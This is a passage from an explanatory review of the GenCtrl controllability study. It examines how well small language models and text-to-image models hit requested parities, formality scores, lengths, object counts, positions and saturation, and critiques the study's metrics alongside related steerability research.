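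If the problem is format, a readout that picks the number out of the surrounding text could raise coverage without any change to the model, but it wouldn't help a model that keeps writing 200 when the user wants an odd number. A tester can tell these cases apart by reading the failed replies or scoring them again with a more forgiving readout. This takes no new dialogues, because the GenCtrl software returns every reply along with its measured value.

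### Random decoding

Cheng and colleagues repeated the five-shot test with random decoding. They set the temperature to 0.7, which favours likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do. They also limited each draw to the 50 most likely tokens and, within those, to the smallest group that held 90% of the probability.

All three models now had a coverage of 1.00. The main text of the paper states that the choice between greedy and random decoding "did not affect the high-level trends", but on this task it removed every difference in coverage between the models. (On the other language tasks, coverage rose or stayed the same.)

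With random decoding, a request for an odd number that always produced 200 under greedy decoding may sometimes produce 31. The settings limit this effect, because the software still always picks a token that holds more than 90% of the probability. So if random decoding produced a parity that greedy decoding never did, there must have been at least one step where no token held more than 90%.

A coverage of 1.00 also means less under random decoding than under greedy decoding. A model that ignored the request and wrote an even or an odd number with equal probability would almost certainly produce both in 72 dialogues from one starting prompt, the number that Theorem 1 requires for two bins. It would get full coverage with 50% accuracy, even though the user had no influence over the result. Under greedy decoding, by contrast, each value in the reachable set has a request that produces it every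 time. The paper's appendix states that exact controllability no longer applies when the model's replies are random. It also reports that the three real models' replies matched the requests less well under random decoding.

The sample size is also a problem. According to the caption on these results, it is the same as under greedy decoding. Two dialogues per starting prompt can show both parities only if one ends in an even number and the other in an odd one, so full coverage would require every model to have written exactly 61 even numbers, 61 odd numbers and nothing unreadable. Yet the same caption describes the replies as more spread out than before, "notably for the even/odd integer task".

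These statements conflict. Qwen3-4B already had an even split under greedy decoding, and the other two models would have moved closer to an even split. A larger number of dialogues would explain the discrepancy, but the bar chart's scale is marked only up to 60 replies, which fits 122 dialogues, not several thousand. The software may have calculated coverage differently for random decoding, or the caption may be wrong. Either way, the three scores of 1.00 are weaker evidence than the greedy results. A rerun with at least 72 dialogues per starting prompt, reporting how often each request succeeded, would show whether random decoding lets users recover from the failed conversations or only makes the parity of the reply less predictable.

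## How well could language models be steered on formality and length?

Cheng and colleagues also asked the three small models for text of a given formality, character count or average word length. With five worked examples in the prompt, coverage ranged from 0.07 to 1.00. Gemma3-4B scored best or joint best on all three tasks, although Qwen3-4B had beaten it on even and odd numbers. Qwen3-4B covered the whole formality scale but hardly any of the range of word lengths.

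### The three tasks

In the formality task, the user asks for a story with a randomly drawn percentage of formality, such as 25.65%, and a neural network scores the reply from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal). The five worked examples are very short and go from 100% formal ("Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace") to 0% ("hey man how's it goin") in steps of 25 percentage points.

All three tasks otherwise follow the even/odd test, but each correction also gives the direction of the error.

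| Task | Possible requests | Readout | Dialogues per starting prompt | Dialogues in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0 to 1 | neural classifier | 204 | 12,444 |
| String length | 1, 2, … 10 characters | character count | 10 | 610 |
| Average word length | 2 to 10 letters | letters per word | 450 | 27,450 |

The totals are for one model and one prompting style.

### Coverage with five worked examples

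The table gives coverage after five turns. The last column shows the coverage of an imaginary program that always repeats whichever of the five worked examples is closest to the request. That column isn't a result from the study.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B | Copying the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| String length | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
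| Average word length | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

For formality, the copying figure assumes that the classifier agrees with the percentages in the prompt. Each example then covers all scores within 0.1 of its own, which is a range of 0.2 for each of the three middle examples and 0.1 for each of the two at the ends.

The models' ranking changed with the task. SmolLM3-3B was far behind Qwen3-4B on formality but ahead of it on word length, where Qwen3-4B did worse than the copying program. Only Gemma3-4B clearly beat the copying program on all three tasks.

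Scores in different rows aren't comparable, as Gemma3-4B's results show. Cheng and colleagues describe its calibration as near perfect on string length, where its coverage was 0.80, and as poor on formality, where its coverage was 1.00. The string-length task has ten requests for ten lengths, so if two requests produce the same length, another length must be missing. The formality task has 204 requests per starting prompt, and five well-spaced scores are enough to cover the scale, so a model can miss most of its targets and still have full coverage.

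Scores on the string-length task are as sensitive to single errors as those on the even/odd task. Two wrong replies out of 610 could have lowered Gemma3-4B's score to 0.80, and five could have lowered Qwen3-4B's to 0.50. Both models' replies mostly matched the request regardless of the starting prompt, while SmolLM3-3B's depended much more on the small talk that came before.

With random decoding, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B still had full coverage on formality, and SmolLM3-3B rose to 0.68. The string-length scores did not change. On word length, Qwen3-4B rose only to 0.09 and Gemma3-4B to 0.64, but SmolLM3-3B rose from 0.18 to 0.51. As with even and odd numbers, more varied output probably explains some of that increase.

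### Worked examples or corrections?

Without worked examples, none of the three models covered the whole formality scale within five turns. Their coverage grew as they received corrections, but all three tended to write formally. This is unsurprising, since chat models normally write complete sentences with capitals and full stops.

Cheng and colleagues used these runs to compare the value of examples and corrections, measuring coverage after one turn with five examples and after five turns with none. Examples helped more for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, while corrections helped more for SmolLM3-3B.

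The examples show the model what several points on the scale look like and give it sentences to imitate. A correction gives it the score of one reply it has already written. In three Qwen3-4B dialogues that the researchers picked at random, the model started from the example closest to the requested percentage and then changed a few words at a time. A model that works this way uses the examples as text to edit as well as information about the scale.

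Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B needed the later turns as well as the examples to reach full coverage. This limits how far the result applies to ordinary use, since most people can paste in a few examples but can't give a model an exact formality score for its last sentence, such as 12.27%.

### Two formality dialogues

In one of the three sampled dialogues, Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65% formality. The prompt's example for 25% is "Wow I'm so tired." Qwen3-4B replied "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. It then received an automatic correction with both numbers and a note that the answer was too informal. Its second reply, "i'm really fed up with the rain today", scored 25.24%, and the dialogue ended. A request for 76.19% went similarly, with a first reply at 64.04% and a second at 76.31%.

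The request for 96.31% formality went worse. Qwen3-4B first produced a paragraph of stiff instructions for writing a formal story, which scored 99.72%. When told that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After the next two corrections, it changed "at once" to "immediately" (99.62%) and then to "without delay" (99.64%). Its fifth and last reply was identical to its second.

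Each time it was told to be less formal, Qwen3-4B swapped one formal phrase for another. A contraction or a casual word might have moved the score further. The target is also harder to hit than it looks. Classifiers usually compute a raw score and pass it through an S-shaped curve that squeezes high values together just below 100%. If this one does, going from 99.64% down to 96.31% takes a change of about 2.4 units in the raw score, compared with only 0.9 for going from 12.27% to 25.24%, which Qwen3-4B did in one correction.

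All five replies still count as successes in the reachable set, because they were less than 3.5 percentage points from the target and the tolerance is 10 points (0.1). The software that sends the corrections evidently applies a stricter standard, since it rejected these replies. The dialogue therefore adds to Qwen3-4B's perfect coverage, even though the model seems not to respond to feedback at all.

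### Overshooting

The model got stuck on the request for 96.31%. Cheng and colleagues also saw the opposite problem, in which a model overcorrects and goes past the target. Control engineers call this overshooting. A heating system overshoots if it warms a cold room past the temperature set on the thermostat.

The scores often swung past the target, although the researchers had expected the models to settle on it because every correction stated both the requested score and the last one. Overshooting was clearest for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with five examples, the two cases in which coverage reached 1.00. Large swings can help coverage because they spread the replies over more of the scale.

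Part of the overshooting may come from the test itself. Under the strict stopping rule, a model can write a reply within 10 points of the target, receive a correction anyway and then move further away. Coverage is measured at turn five, so the earlier reply no longer counts. A rerun that stopped each dialogue once a reply came within 10 points of the target would show how much of the overshooting remains.

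### What a formality percentage measures

A person asked for a story that is 25.65% formal wouldn't know what to write, because the number has no meaning outside the classifier that produces it. The classifier that Cheng and colleagues cite comes from a 2023 paper by Babakov and colleagues, which introduced s-nlp's *roberta-base-formality-ranker*, a small network trained on English sentences. It learned from one dataset to tell formal sentences from informal ones and from another to rank sentences by formality, but neither dataset defines what 25% formal should mean.

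The classifier labels 91% of sentences correctly on its main test set. It previously relied too heavily on punctuation and capital letters, so s-nlp added training sentences with altered case and no punctuation. Its accuracy is still only 82% on all-lower-case text without punctuation. Both of Qwen3-4B's replies to the 25.65% request were written this way.

The classifier's ranking of sentences also agrees only partly with human ratings. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings, is between 0.73 and 0.76 for emails, blogs and online answers, and 0.40 for news. A reply that scores 60% may therefore seem less formal to readers than one that scores 50%.

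These weaknesses matter most for calibration. Qwen3-4B had the best result, with a median error of 0.09, meaning that for half of the starting prompts its replies were on average no more than 9 points from the request. Random scores would be about 33 points off on average. But the copying program would be only 6.25 points off if the classifier gave the five example sentences the same percentages as the prompt does. So either the classifier scores those sentences differently, or Qwen3-4B lost accuracy by rewriting them. Running the classifier on the five sentences would show which.

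Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested formality without asking for a percentage. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, they asked models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write the same piece at five levels of formality. GPT-4.1 then compared the versions in pairs and judged which was more formal. The rank correlation between the intended and judged order averaged between 0.80 and 1.00, depending on the model and the type of text. Models of that size can therefore make a text more or less formal on request, even if they can't match a score on someone else's scale.

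*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length without neural classifiers, so that the scorer's errors wouldn't be mistaken for the model's. It scored formality with a fixed formula based on parts of speech. The requests used plain words, such as "slightly more formal", but the models still changed the text too much or too little. For Meta's Llama3.1-8B, the median error was two-thirds of the change requested. Chang and colleagues expected some error, since "slightly" doesn't specify exactly how much change the tester wants.

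Poor calibration on formality therefore has causes beyond one unreliable classifier, but it doesn't show that a model has no grasp of formality. Coverage is easier to defend because it doesn't require the model to know the scale. SmolLM3-3B's coverage of 0.57 means that, for each remaining part of the scale, at least one starting prompt never led there, whatever percentage the user named. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B had no such gaps under the same classifier, so not knowing the scale doesn't explain the difference between the models, at least for this classifier and these prompts.

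These scores don't measure the quality of the reply in other respects. "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once" isn't really a story, but it counts because the readout measures only formality. When Labroo and colleagues also asked for a certain level of assertiveness, control of formality got worse. For the 11-billion-parameter Llama model writing arguments, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.41 when the level of assertiveness varied at random. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that Llama3.3-70B tended to make a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read.

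### Why string length is the fairest test

String length has none of these measurement problems. The scale is exact, the model can define a character, and every length has many correct answers. A person could do the task easily.

Counting letters is less natural for a language model, which reads and writes tokens instead of single letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested how well small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models count letters in words, and found accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave the same answer, usually 1, whatever the word. Tokens may not be the whole explanation. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy on character tasks falls steadily as words get longer, and that on counting questions, the number of letters to count affects accuracy more than how the word splits into tokens.

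In that context, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did rather well. Writing a string of a requested length is easier than counting the letters in a given word, because the model can choose a word whose length it has already seen. The prompt supplies five such words, and the corrections give an exact count after every miss.

The remaining failures are harder to excuse than the ones on formality. For each of two lengths between 1 and 10, there was at least one harmless opening from which Gemma3-4B couldn't be steered to write a string of that length, even with worked examples and exact feedback. Qwen3-4B had five such lengths and SmolLM3-3B had six. As with even and odd numbers, the scores don't measure how common such openings are.

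### Average word length and the stock sentences

The word-length task is hard for people as well, especially near the top of the range. English sentences depend on short words such as "the", "of" and "to", and a writer aiming for an average of 10 letters can use almost none of them. "Scientists frequently reconsider hypotheses" averages 10 letters per word, but few people would come up with such a sentence quickly. All three models tended to fail when the requested average was high.

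The worked examples don't help much there. Four of the five average between 3 and 4 letters per word, which leaves most of the range without an example. The fifth, "Stop redistribution!", is labeled as averaging exactly 10. "Stop" has 4 letters and "redistribution" has 14, so the average is 9, or 9.5 if the software counted the exclamation mark as a letter. A model that copied this example when asked for 10 would get a correction saying its words were too short.

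Low coverage at the long end is therefore weak evidence about whether a model follows instructions. Qwen3-4B's low coverage is stronger evidence, because Cheng and colleagues report that the model tended to fall back on stock sentences, such as "A cat sat on a mat" and "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". The first has an average of 2.17 letters per word and the second exactly 4. With the tolerance of 0.1 on either side, these two sentences alone would give a coverage of 0.05, close to Qwen3-4B's score of 0.07.

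Neither the difficulty of long words nor the faulty example explains this. The prompt contains correct examples for averages of 3, 3.5, 3.7 and 4 letters, and a model that repeated those four from every starting prompt would have had a coverage of 0.10. With the same examples and corrections, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range from 2 to 10 letters.

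## Could image generators deliver the count, position and saturation requested?

Cheng and colleagues also tried their method on four text-to-image models, asking for a certain number of objects, an object in a certain place, or a certain colour saturation. FLUX-s, the best model at counting, drew more objects when the prompt contained a higher number, but was off by about 3.5 objects on average. On the position task, objects tended to appear in the centre of the picture regardless of the position requested. Two of the models produced pictures of every saturation, but the saturation was almost unrelated to the percentage in the prompt.

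### Four models and three tasks

The paper labels the models FLUX-s, FLUX-d, SDXL and DMD2 without spelling out the names. The first two are presumably FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.1 dev, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024. SDXL is a 2023 model from Stability AI. DMD2 is a training method that makes image generators faster, and the label probably refers to a version of SDXL that the method's developers trained with it.

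All four models start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. SDXL and FLUX.1 dev usually take dozens of steps, while schnell and DMD2 need only a few. SDXL processes prompts with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and FLUX.1 uses both CLIP and T5, a language model.

| Task | Example prompt | Possible requests | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | "White background. 7 apples." | 0 to 20 | objects found by a detector |
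| Position | "White background. Apple at the top left of the image." | four corners and centre | grid cell where a detector finds the object |
| Saturation | "Generate an image with 40% saturation." | 0% to 100% | measured saturation, with a tolerance of 0.1 |

The first two tasks use objects such as apples, chairs and traffic lights, drawn from the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each object has its own scores in these tasks, whereas in the language experiments each starting prompt did.

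### Counting up to twenty

For the median object, FLUX-s had correlations above 0.9 between the requested and detected numbers, and an average error of 3.52 objects. Drawing ten objects every time would give an average error of 5.24, so FLUX-s did only somewhat better than that.

The correlations are less impressive than they look. The table compares FLUX-s with two hypothetical models. One draws the exact number of objects requested up to ten, and draws ten for any larger request. The other always draws 65% of the number requested, rounded to a whole number.

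| Model | Rank correlation (ρ) | Linear correlation (R) | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-s, median object | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 3.52 | plotted without a figure |
| Right up to 10, then always 10 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| Always 65% of the request | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.67 |

The first imaginary model draws the same number of objects whether the request is for 12 or 20. Its rank correlation is still above 0.9, its linear correlation is just under 0.9, and its average error is smaller than that of FLUX-s. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether FLUX-s follows numbers above ten at all.

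The other three models did worse, and results for all four varied widely from one object to another. The error scale on the paper's chart runs to 50 objects, but a model that drew nothing would be off by only 10 on average. For errors near the top of that scale, the detector must have found far more objects than the prompt specified.

### What the detector misses

The detector makes mistakes too. Cheng and colleagues cite the 2023 paper that introduced OWLv2, a neural network that looks for whatever kind of object the user names. If FLUX-s had always drawn the right number of objects and the detector had found 65% of them, the scores would be those in the last row of the table.

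In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) report that detectors miss many objects in densely crowded images. They paid people to count the objects in 3,088 generated images and ran three detectors, including OWLv2, on the same images. One of the three, Grounding DINO, found fewer objects in one model's images when the prompt specified 25 than when it specified 12, although people counted more.

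Some pictures don't have a clear object count, even for people. Two people counting independently agreed on only 33% of SDXL pictures, compared with 75% for FLUX.1 dev. The disagreement comes mostly from the pictures, since 64 of 66 answers were exactly right on clean test images with a known number of objects. An SDXL picture may contain merged or half-formed objects, which no detector could count definitively.

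In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) combined three detectors and compared the result with human counts. The correlation was above 0.80 for requests of up to 50 objects, but using any single detector instead changed the average score by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detectors are thus better at showing which pictures contain more objects than at giving the exact number, so the correlations for FLUX-s are more trustworthy than its error of 3.52.

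Errors in automatic counting can also distort comparisons between image generators. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked automatic counts of two to six objects or parts against human counts. Most of the automatic counters were language models that accept images. Every setup of these models showed a smaller gap between two image generators than people found, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When Li and colleagues added a third generator, all four setups they tried reversed the human ranking of it against one of the first two.

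The plain white background in the GenCtrl prompts probably helps the detector, since it leaves little else to mistake for an object. Having people count the objects in a sample of the FLUX-s pictures would show how much of the error comes from the generator rather than the detector.

### Placing an object

For the position task, the software divides the picture into a grid of nine equal cells. A user can request any of the four corner cells or the central one. An object in any of the other four cells counts as being in none of these positions.

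According to the paper's main text, the models controlled position even less well than count. They put objects in the centre most often, then in the bottom corners, and least often in the top corners. A model that always drew the object in the centre would be right for one request in five. FLUX-s was the most accurate of the four models, but still far from perfect.

The size of the objects may explain part of the drift to the centre. The paper doesn't specify whether the whole object must lie inside a cell or only its midpoint. If only the midpoint must, an object wider than two-thirds of the picture can't be in a corner unless the picture's edge cuts part of it off. If the whole object must, the limit is one-third. A prompt for one object on a white background may produce something like a product photograph, in which the object usually fills much of the frame. A large bus drawn slightly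 to the left could therefore count as central, even though the word "left" had some effect.

The appendix nevertheless describes FLUX-s as "theoretically controllable" on this task, because it reached every position. This is probably true of some of the objects, or of all 80 taken together, but not of each object separately. With 80 objects and five positions there are 400 prompts, and the paper's bar chart, whose scale ends at 200 pictures, is consistent with one picture per prompt. Each object would then have only five pictures, and it could reach all five positions only if every picture put it somewhere different. Any mistakes would have to be swaps, such as left for right, and the model could not favour the centre.

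### Saturation: full reach, almost no calibration

Saturation is the strength of the colours in a picture, from 0 for a grey picture to 1 for one made up entirely of pure colours. FLUX-s and SDXL produced pictures across the whole scale, but the correlation between the pictures' saturation and the percentage requested was below 0.1 for both models. FLUX-d and DMD2 left gaps in the scale.

Saturation is the study's clearest case of a model that can produce every value but doesn't produce the one the user names. Changing 37% to 38% in the prompt can change what the picture shows, for example from a grey street to a red flower, so the saturation might change randomly rather than by one point.

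As with even and odd numbers, random output would be enough for full coverage. A program that ignored the request and chose each picture's saturation at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, would leave part of the scale uncovered in fewer than one in 10,000 tests of 104 pictures. The correlation between its saturations and those requested would be close to zero, as it was for FLUX-s and SDXL.

Yue and Vance found something similar with large counts. They kept the random noise fixed and changed only the number in the prompt. For requests above ten in Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing the number altered the count about as much as changing the noise did. The larger of two requests produced the larger count only about half the time.

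The prompt may be part of the problem. The prompt appendix has a shorter version with only a percentage and the word "saturation". That version doesn't specify a subject, so the subject could vary freely from image to image, changing the colours too. Captions also rarely give saturation as a percentage, so the models may have had few examples to learn from. A fairer test would specify a subject and ask for "muted colours" or "vivid colours".

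GenCtrl describes saturation as "not controllable" in its main text but calls FLUX-s and SDXL "theoretically controllable" on the same task in its appendix. The main text uses the word in its everyday sense, that users get the saturation they name, while the appendix uses the formal sense, which only requires that some request leads to each value. The same difference in meaning separates the conclusion that FLUX-s "failed to control for object location" from the appendix. For FLUX-d and DMD2, "not controllable" is right in both senses.

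In the formal sense, a controller for saturation could be a lookup table. Someone could request many percentages, record the saturation of each picture, and find that requesting 12% gives a vivid one. This works only if the same prompt always gives the same picture. The table would also be useless for most purposes, since adding "a dog" to the prompt or starting from different noise would probably change every entry. The model that swaps odd and even numbers can be controlled with one simple rule that applies to every request.

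### One turn and an empty starting prompt

All the image tests began with an empty starting prompt and ended after one turn. With a single starting prompt, the controllable set is the same as the reachable set. The tests therefore show what the models can produce when no text comes before the request, but not whether they could still produce it after other text. Differences between starting prompts lowered the language models' scores on the even/odd task. An image generator's starting text could describe a style or a scene, such as a watercolour of a harbour, before the user asks for seven boats.

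The image models also received no worked examples or corrections. The language models controlled formality better when given both, so comparing their five-turn scores with the image models' scores would be unfair.

Testing a single turn made sense for these four models because most people use them by typing one prompt. Newer products let users ask for changes to a picture in conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, and Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that it follows instructions better across several turns. A test of such a product could include corrections like "You drew nine apples, but I asked for seven."

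### How accurate are image generators now?

The best image generators now usually draw up to four objects correctly and place one object above, below or beside another. When asked for a dozen or more objects, they still fail most of the time.

GenEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, covers the easier tasks. Its prompts include at most four objects, and its position prompts describe how two objects relate, such as a toothbrush below a pizza, whereas in the GenCtrl task the user names a place in the frame. The table lists GenEval scores from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) beside the human counts that Yue and Vance collected for larger requests. For pairs of pictures generated from the same noise but with different requested counts, the last column gives the share in which the larger request led to more objects, where 50% is chance.

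| Model | Counting up to 4 | Relative position | Exact count, 12 to 30 objects | Larger request gives more objects, 12 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 39% | 15% | 3% | 65% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 79% | 20% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen-Image | 89% | 76% | 21% | 78% |

FLUX.1 dev, presumably one of the four models in the GenCtrl study, handles small counts fairly well, but above ten the number in the prompt no longer controls how many objects appear. When prompted for 30 objects, it typically produced one or two. Qwen-Image, a 2025 model from Alibaba, is also usually wrong above ten, but it tends to produce more objects when more are requested.

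Scores on GenEval have since risen further. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports 85% on position for its own model, and the best model in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* scores 94% on counting and 93% on position. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), extra training that rewarded a model for correct pictures raised its counting score from 55% to 94% and its position score from 16% to 94%.

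At this level, many of the remaining failures are detector errors. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and rated 35 of 41 counting failures and 32 of 36 position failures as correct.

Accuracy falls quickly as the tasks get harder. Wadhwa and colleagues tested nine systems on requests for up to 100 objects. A perfect count scored 1, and larger relative errors scored lower. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. Their OpenAI pictures date from early 2025, so they don't represent the company's current models. *SpatialGuard* (2026) found that strong generators place objects less reliably when a prompt sets several spatial conditions.

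*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer models on 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible. One category covers large or exact quantities, including counts, angles and instrument readings. Google's Nano Banana Pro met every condition in 17.1% of these tasks and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 in 13.2%, compared with 3.3% for FLUX.1 dev and 3.2% for FLUX.1 schnell. In the spatial category, which includes perspective and unfolded solids, GPT-Image-2.5 scored highest among the image generators, at 18.4%.

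GPT-6 Astra, a language model that made its pictures by writing programs to draw them, scored 40.8% on quantities, more than twice the score of any image generator working from the original prompts. A program can repeat a shape exactly 35 times, but its pictures were usually less attractive than those of the best image generators.

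## Do larger and newer models do better?

The main GenCtrl experiments used small language models, with three or four billion parameters. In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues found that larger models were easier to control, but the largest they tried had 14 billion parameters. They didn't test any of the most capable models of the time, so their figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a GenCtrl test of those. Studies using other methods suggest that stronger models come closer to the amount of change a user asks for, but still alter things the user didn't mention and often miss an exact number.

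### Five sizes of Qwen3

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, without giving them worked examples. They expected the larger models to be more controllable because larger models can behave in more varied ways, and control theory links that flexibility to controllability.

| Task | Coverage | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | rises up to 14B | biggest gain from 0.6B to 1.7B, levels off at 4B or 8B |
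| String length | rises up to 14B, mostly from 0.6B to 1.7B | biggest gain from 0.6B to 1.7B, then levels off |
| Average word length | rises up to 14B, with a jump at 4B | rises up to 14B, with a jump at 4B |

The paper shows these results only as plots, which make the trends clear but not the coverage scores. The caption and main text also describe the formality test differently. According to the caption, the test lasted one turn and the correlation with the request levelled off around 8B. According to the main text, it lasted five turns and calibration levelled off at 4B. The axis label for coverage refers to turn five, which supports the main text on the number of turns. If the test did last five turns, the models fell short even after up to four corrections.

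The error scale on the string-length plot is marked only up to 0.15. An average error of 0.15 characters would be nearly perfect, so correlation could improve only slightly between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but it rises a lot. The errors are probably fractions of the range instead of characters.

For average word length, Cheng and colleagues call the jump at 4B a "sudden phase transition". But they tested nothing between 1.7B and 4B, so the improvement could have been steady over that range. Qwen3-4B was also still far from full control. Even with worked examples, it covered much less of the range of average word lengths than Gemma3-4B, a model of about the same size, so size isn't the only factor on this task.

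### An average error of 0.25

On formality, even the 14B model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with a third for random scores.

A model that ignored the request and always wrote text scoring 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25. So would a model that wrote text scoring 0 for every request below 50% and 1 for every request above it, though it would follow the user much better, with a correlation of 0.87 between request and result. The error therefore has to be read together with the correlations, which did rise with model size.

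Worked examples seem to have helped more than size. Given five examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 after five turns, much lower than the 14B model's error without any. One likely reason is that a few labelled sentences give some indication of what this classifier would score at 26%, while a larger model has no more information about that than a smaller one. That lack of information may also be why calibration stopped improving.

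### Changing one thing without changing another

The Qwen3 comparison measures one attribute at a time, so it can't show whether a model makes a text more formal without also making it longer or harder to read. Chang and colleagues measured such side effects when models rewrote texts. They tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, several DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, and OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini.

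They scored every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named three of these attributes, chosen at random, and the fourth had to stay the same. The main test used 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses, with 32 goals for each text, for a total of 2,048 requests.

Let z₀ be the source text's position, z\* the goal and ẑ the position of the rewritten text. The steering error is the distance from the result to the goal, ‖z\* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

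- *miscalibration*, the error along the line from z₀ to z\*, divided by the distance the user asked for, ‖z\* − z₀‖;
- *orthogonality*, the error at right angles to that line, divided by the distance the text actually moved, ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.5 without changing its formality. The model raises both to 0.4. It has made half the requested change in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.5. The text has moved 0.1 in difficulty and 0.1 in formality, a straight-line distance of 0.141, so orthogonality is 0.1/0.141, or 0.71.

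Moving from Llama3.1-8B to the 70B version cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly changed. The best Llama model on this measure, Llama3.3-70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718, almost the same as in the example. Its typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one. In the other model families, miscalibration also fell in larger and newer models, while orthogonality stayed high.

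Some of these side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing, where difficult texts are often formal too. Llama3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions.

A better prompt reduced miscalibration about as much as a larger model did. With more specific instructions, and without the usual warning to leave everything else alone, Llama3.1-8B had a miscalibration of 0.444, slightly better than the 70B version with the standard prompt. Choosing the best of four rewrites by Llama3.1-8B also helped, giving a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did, but the researchers found them by measuring each rewrite's distance from the goal, which an ordinary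 user can't easily do.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama3.1-8B to reduce its steering error on two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's orthogonality score was inflated because it copied the source text unchanged for 13% of the requests, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

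All of these tests lasted a single turn, so they don't show whether a larger model makes better use of corrections.

### What people can get a model to write

Chang and colleagues used software to write the requests. Vafa and colleagues had people do the prompting, and split the shortfall between the best imaginable output and the one a user ends up with into two parts:

r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

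Here r is the user's rating of an output, h is the output the user gets, X is the set of all possible outputs, S is the set the model can produce, and r\* is the highest rating within a set. The first bracket is the producibility gap, which is large when the model can't make anything the user would like. The second is the steerability gap, which is large when the model could make something the user would like, but the user doesn't get it.

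Vafa and colleagues isolated the steerability gap by asking people to get a model to reproduce one of its own earlier outputs. The model can produce that output, so any shortfall comes from the steering.

The test covered five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama3.3-70B. Each model first rewrote news headlines in a particular style. Then 62 people, working on 118 of these headlines, had five attempts each to steer the model from the original headline to the rewritten one. They couldn't use words from the rewritten headline, because that would have let them dictate the answer.

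Other people rated the results and were very satisfied with only 17% of them. The last attempt was closer to the goal than the first only about half the time, no better than chance.

This task is harder than normal use because certain words are banned, and many headlines can fit the same description, so a poor match doesn't prove that the model failed to follow instructions. The lack of progress over five attempts is stronger evidence of that. It resembles the overshooting in the GenCtrl dialogues, although those models received exact scores and these people had to judge for themselves what to change.

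A larger study of ten image generators gave similar results. Raters were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts to recreate a picture, and the fifth attempt was closer than the first 62% of the time. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. A language model that rewrote each person's first prompt without seeing the target picture achieved 52% of the improvement that people did, so much of people's progress may have come from having several tries.

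Changing the way people steered the model helped more. In one experiment with an older image generator, people chose between suggested variations of a picture instead of rewriting the prompt. After researchers trained the software to make useful suggestions, the final picture was closer to the goal than the first one in 74% of cases, compared with 55% when people rewrote their prompts.

### Exact word counts in 2026

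More recent models still have trouble with exact lengths when they answer without reasoning first. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave 13 models 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered every request three times, in several wordings with the same meaning.

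The table gives the results for eleven of the models. The main analysis leaves out two Gemini models whose scores were at the floor.

| Instruction | Exactly right | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 2.96 |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | 0.67 |

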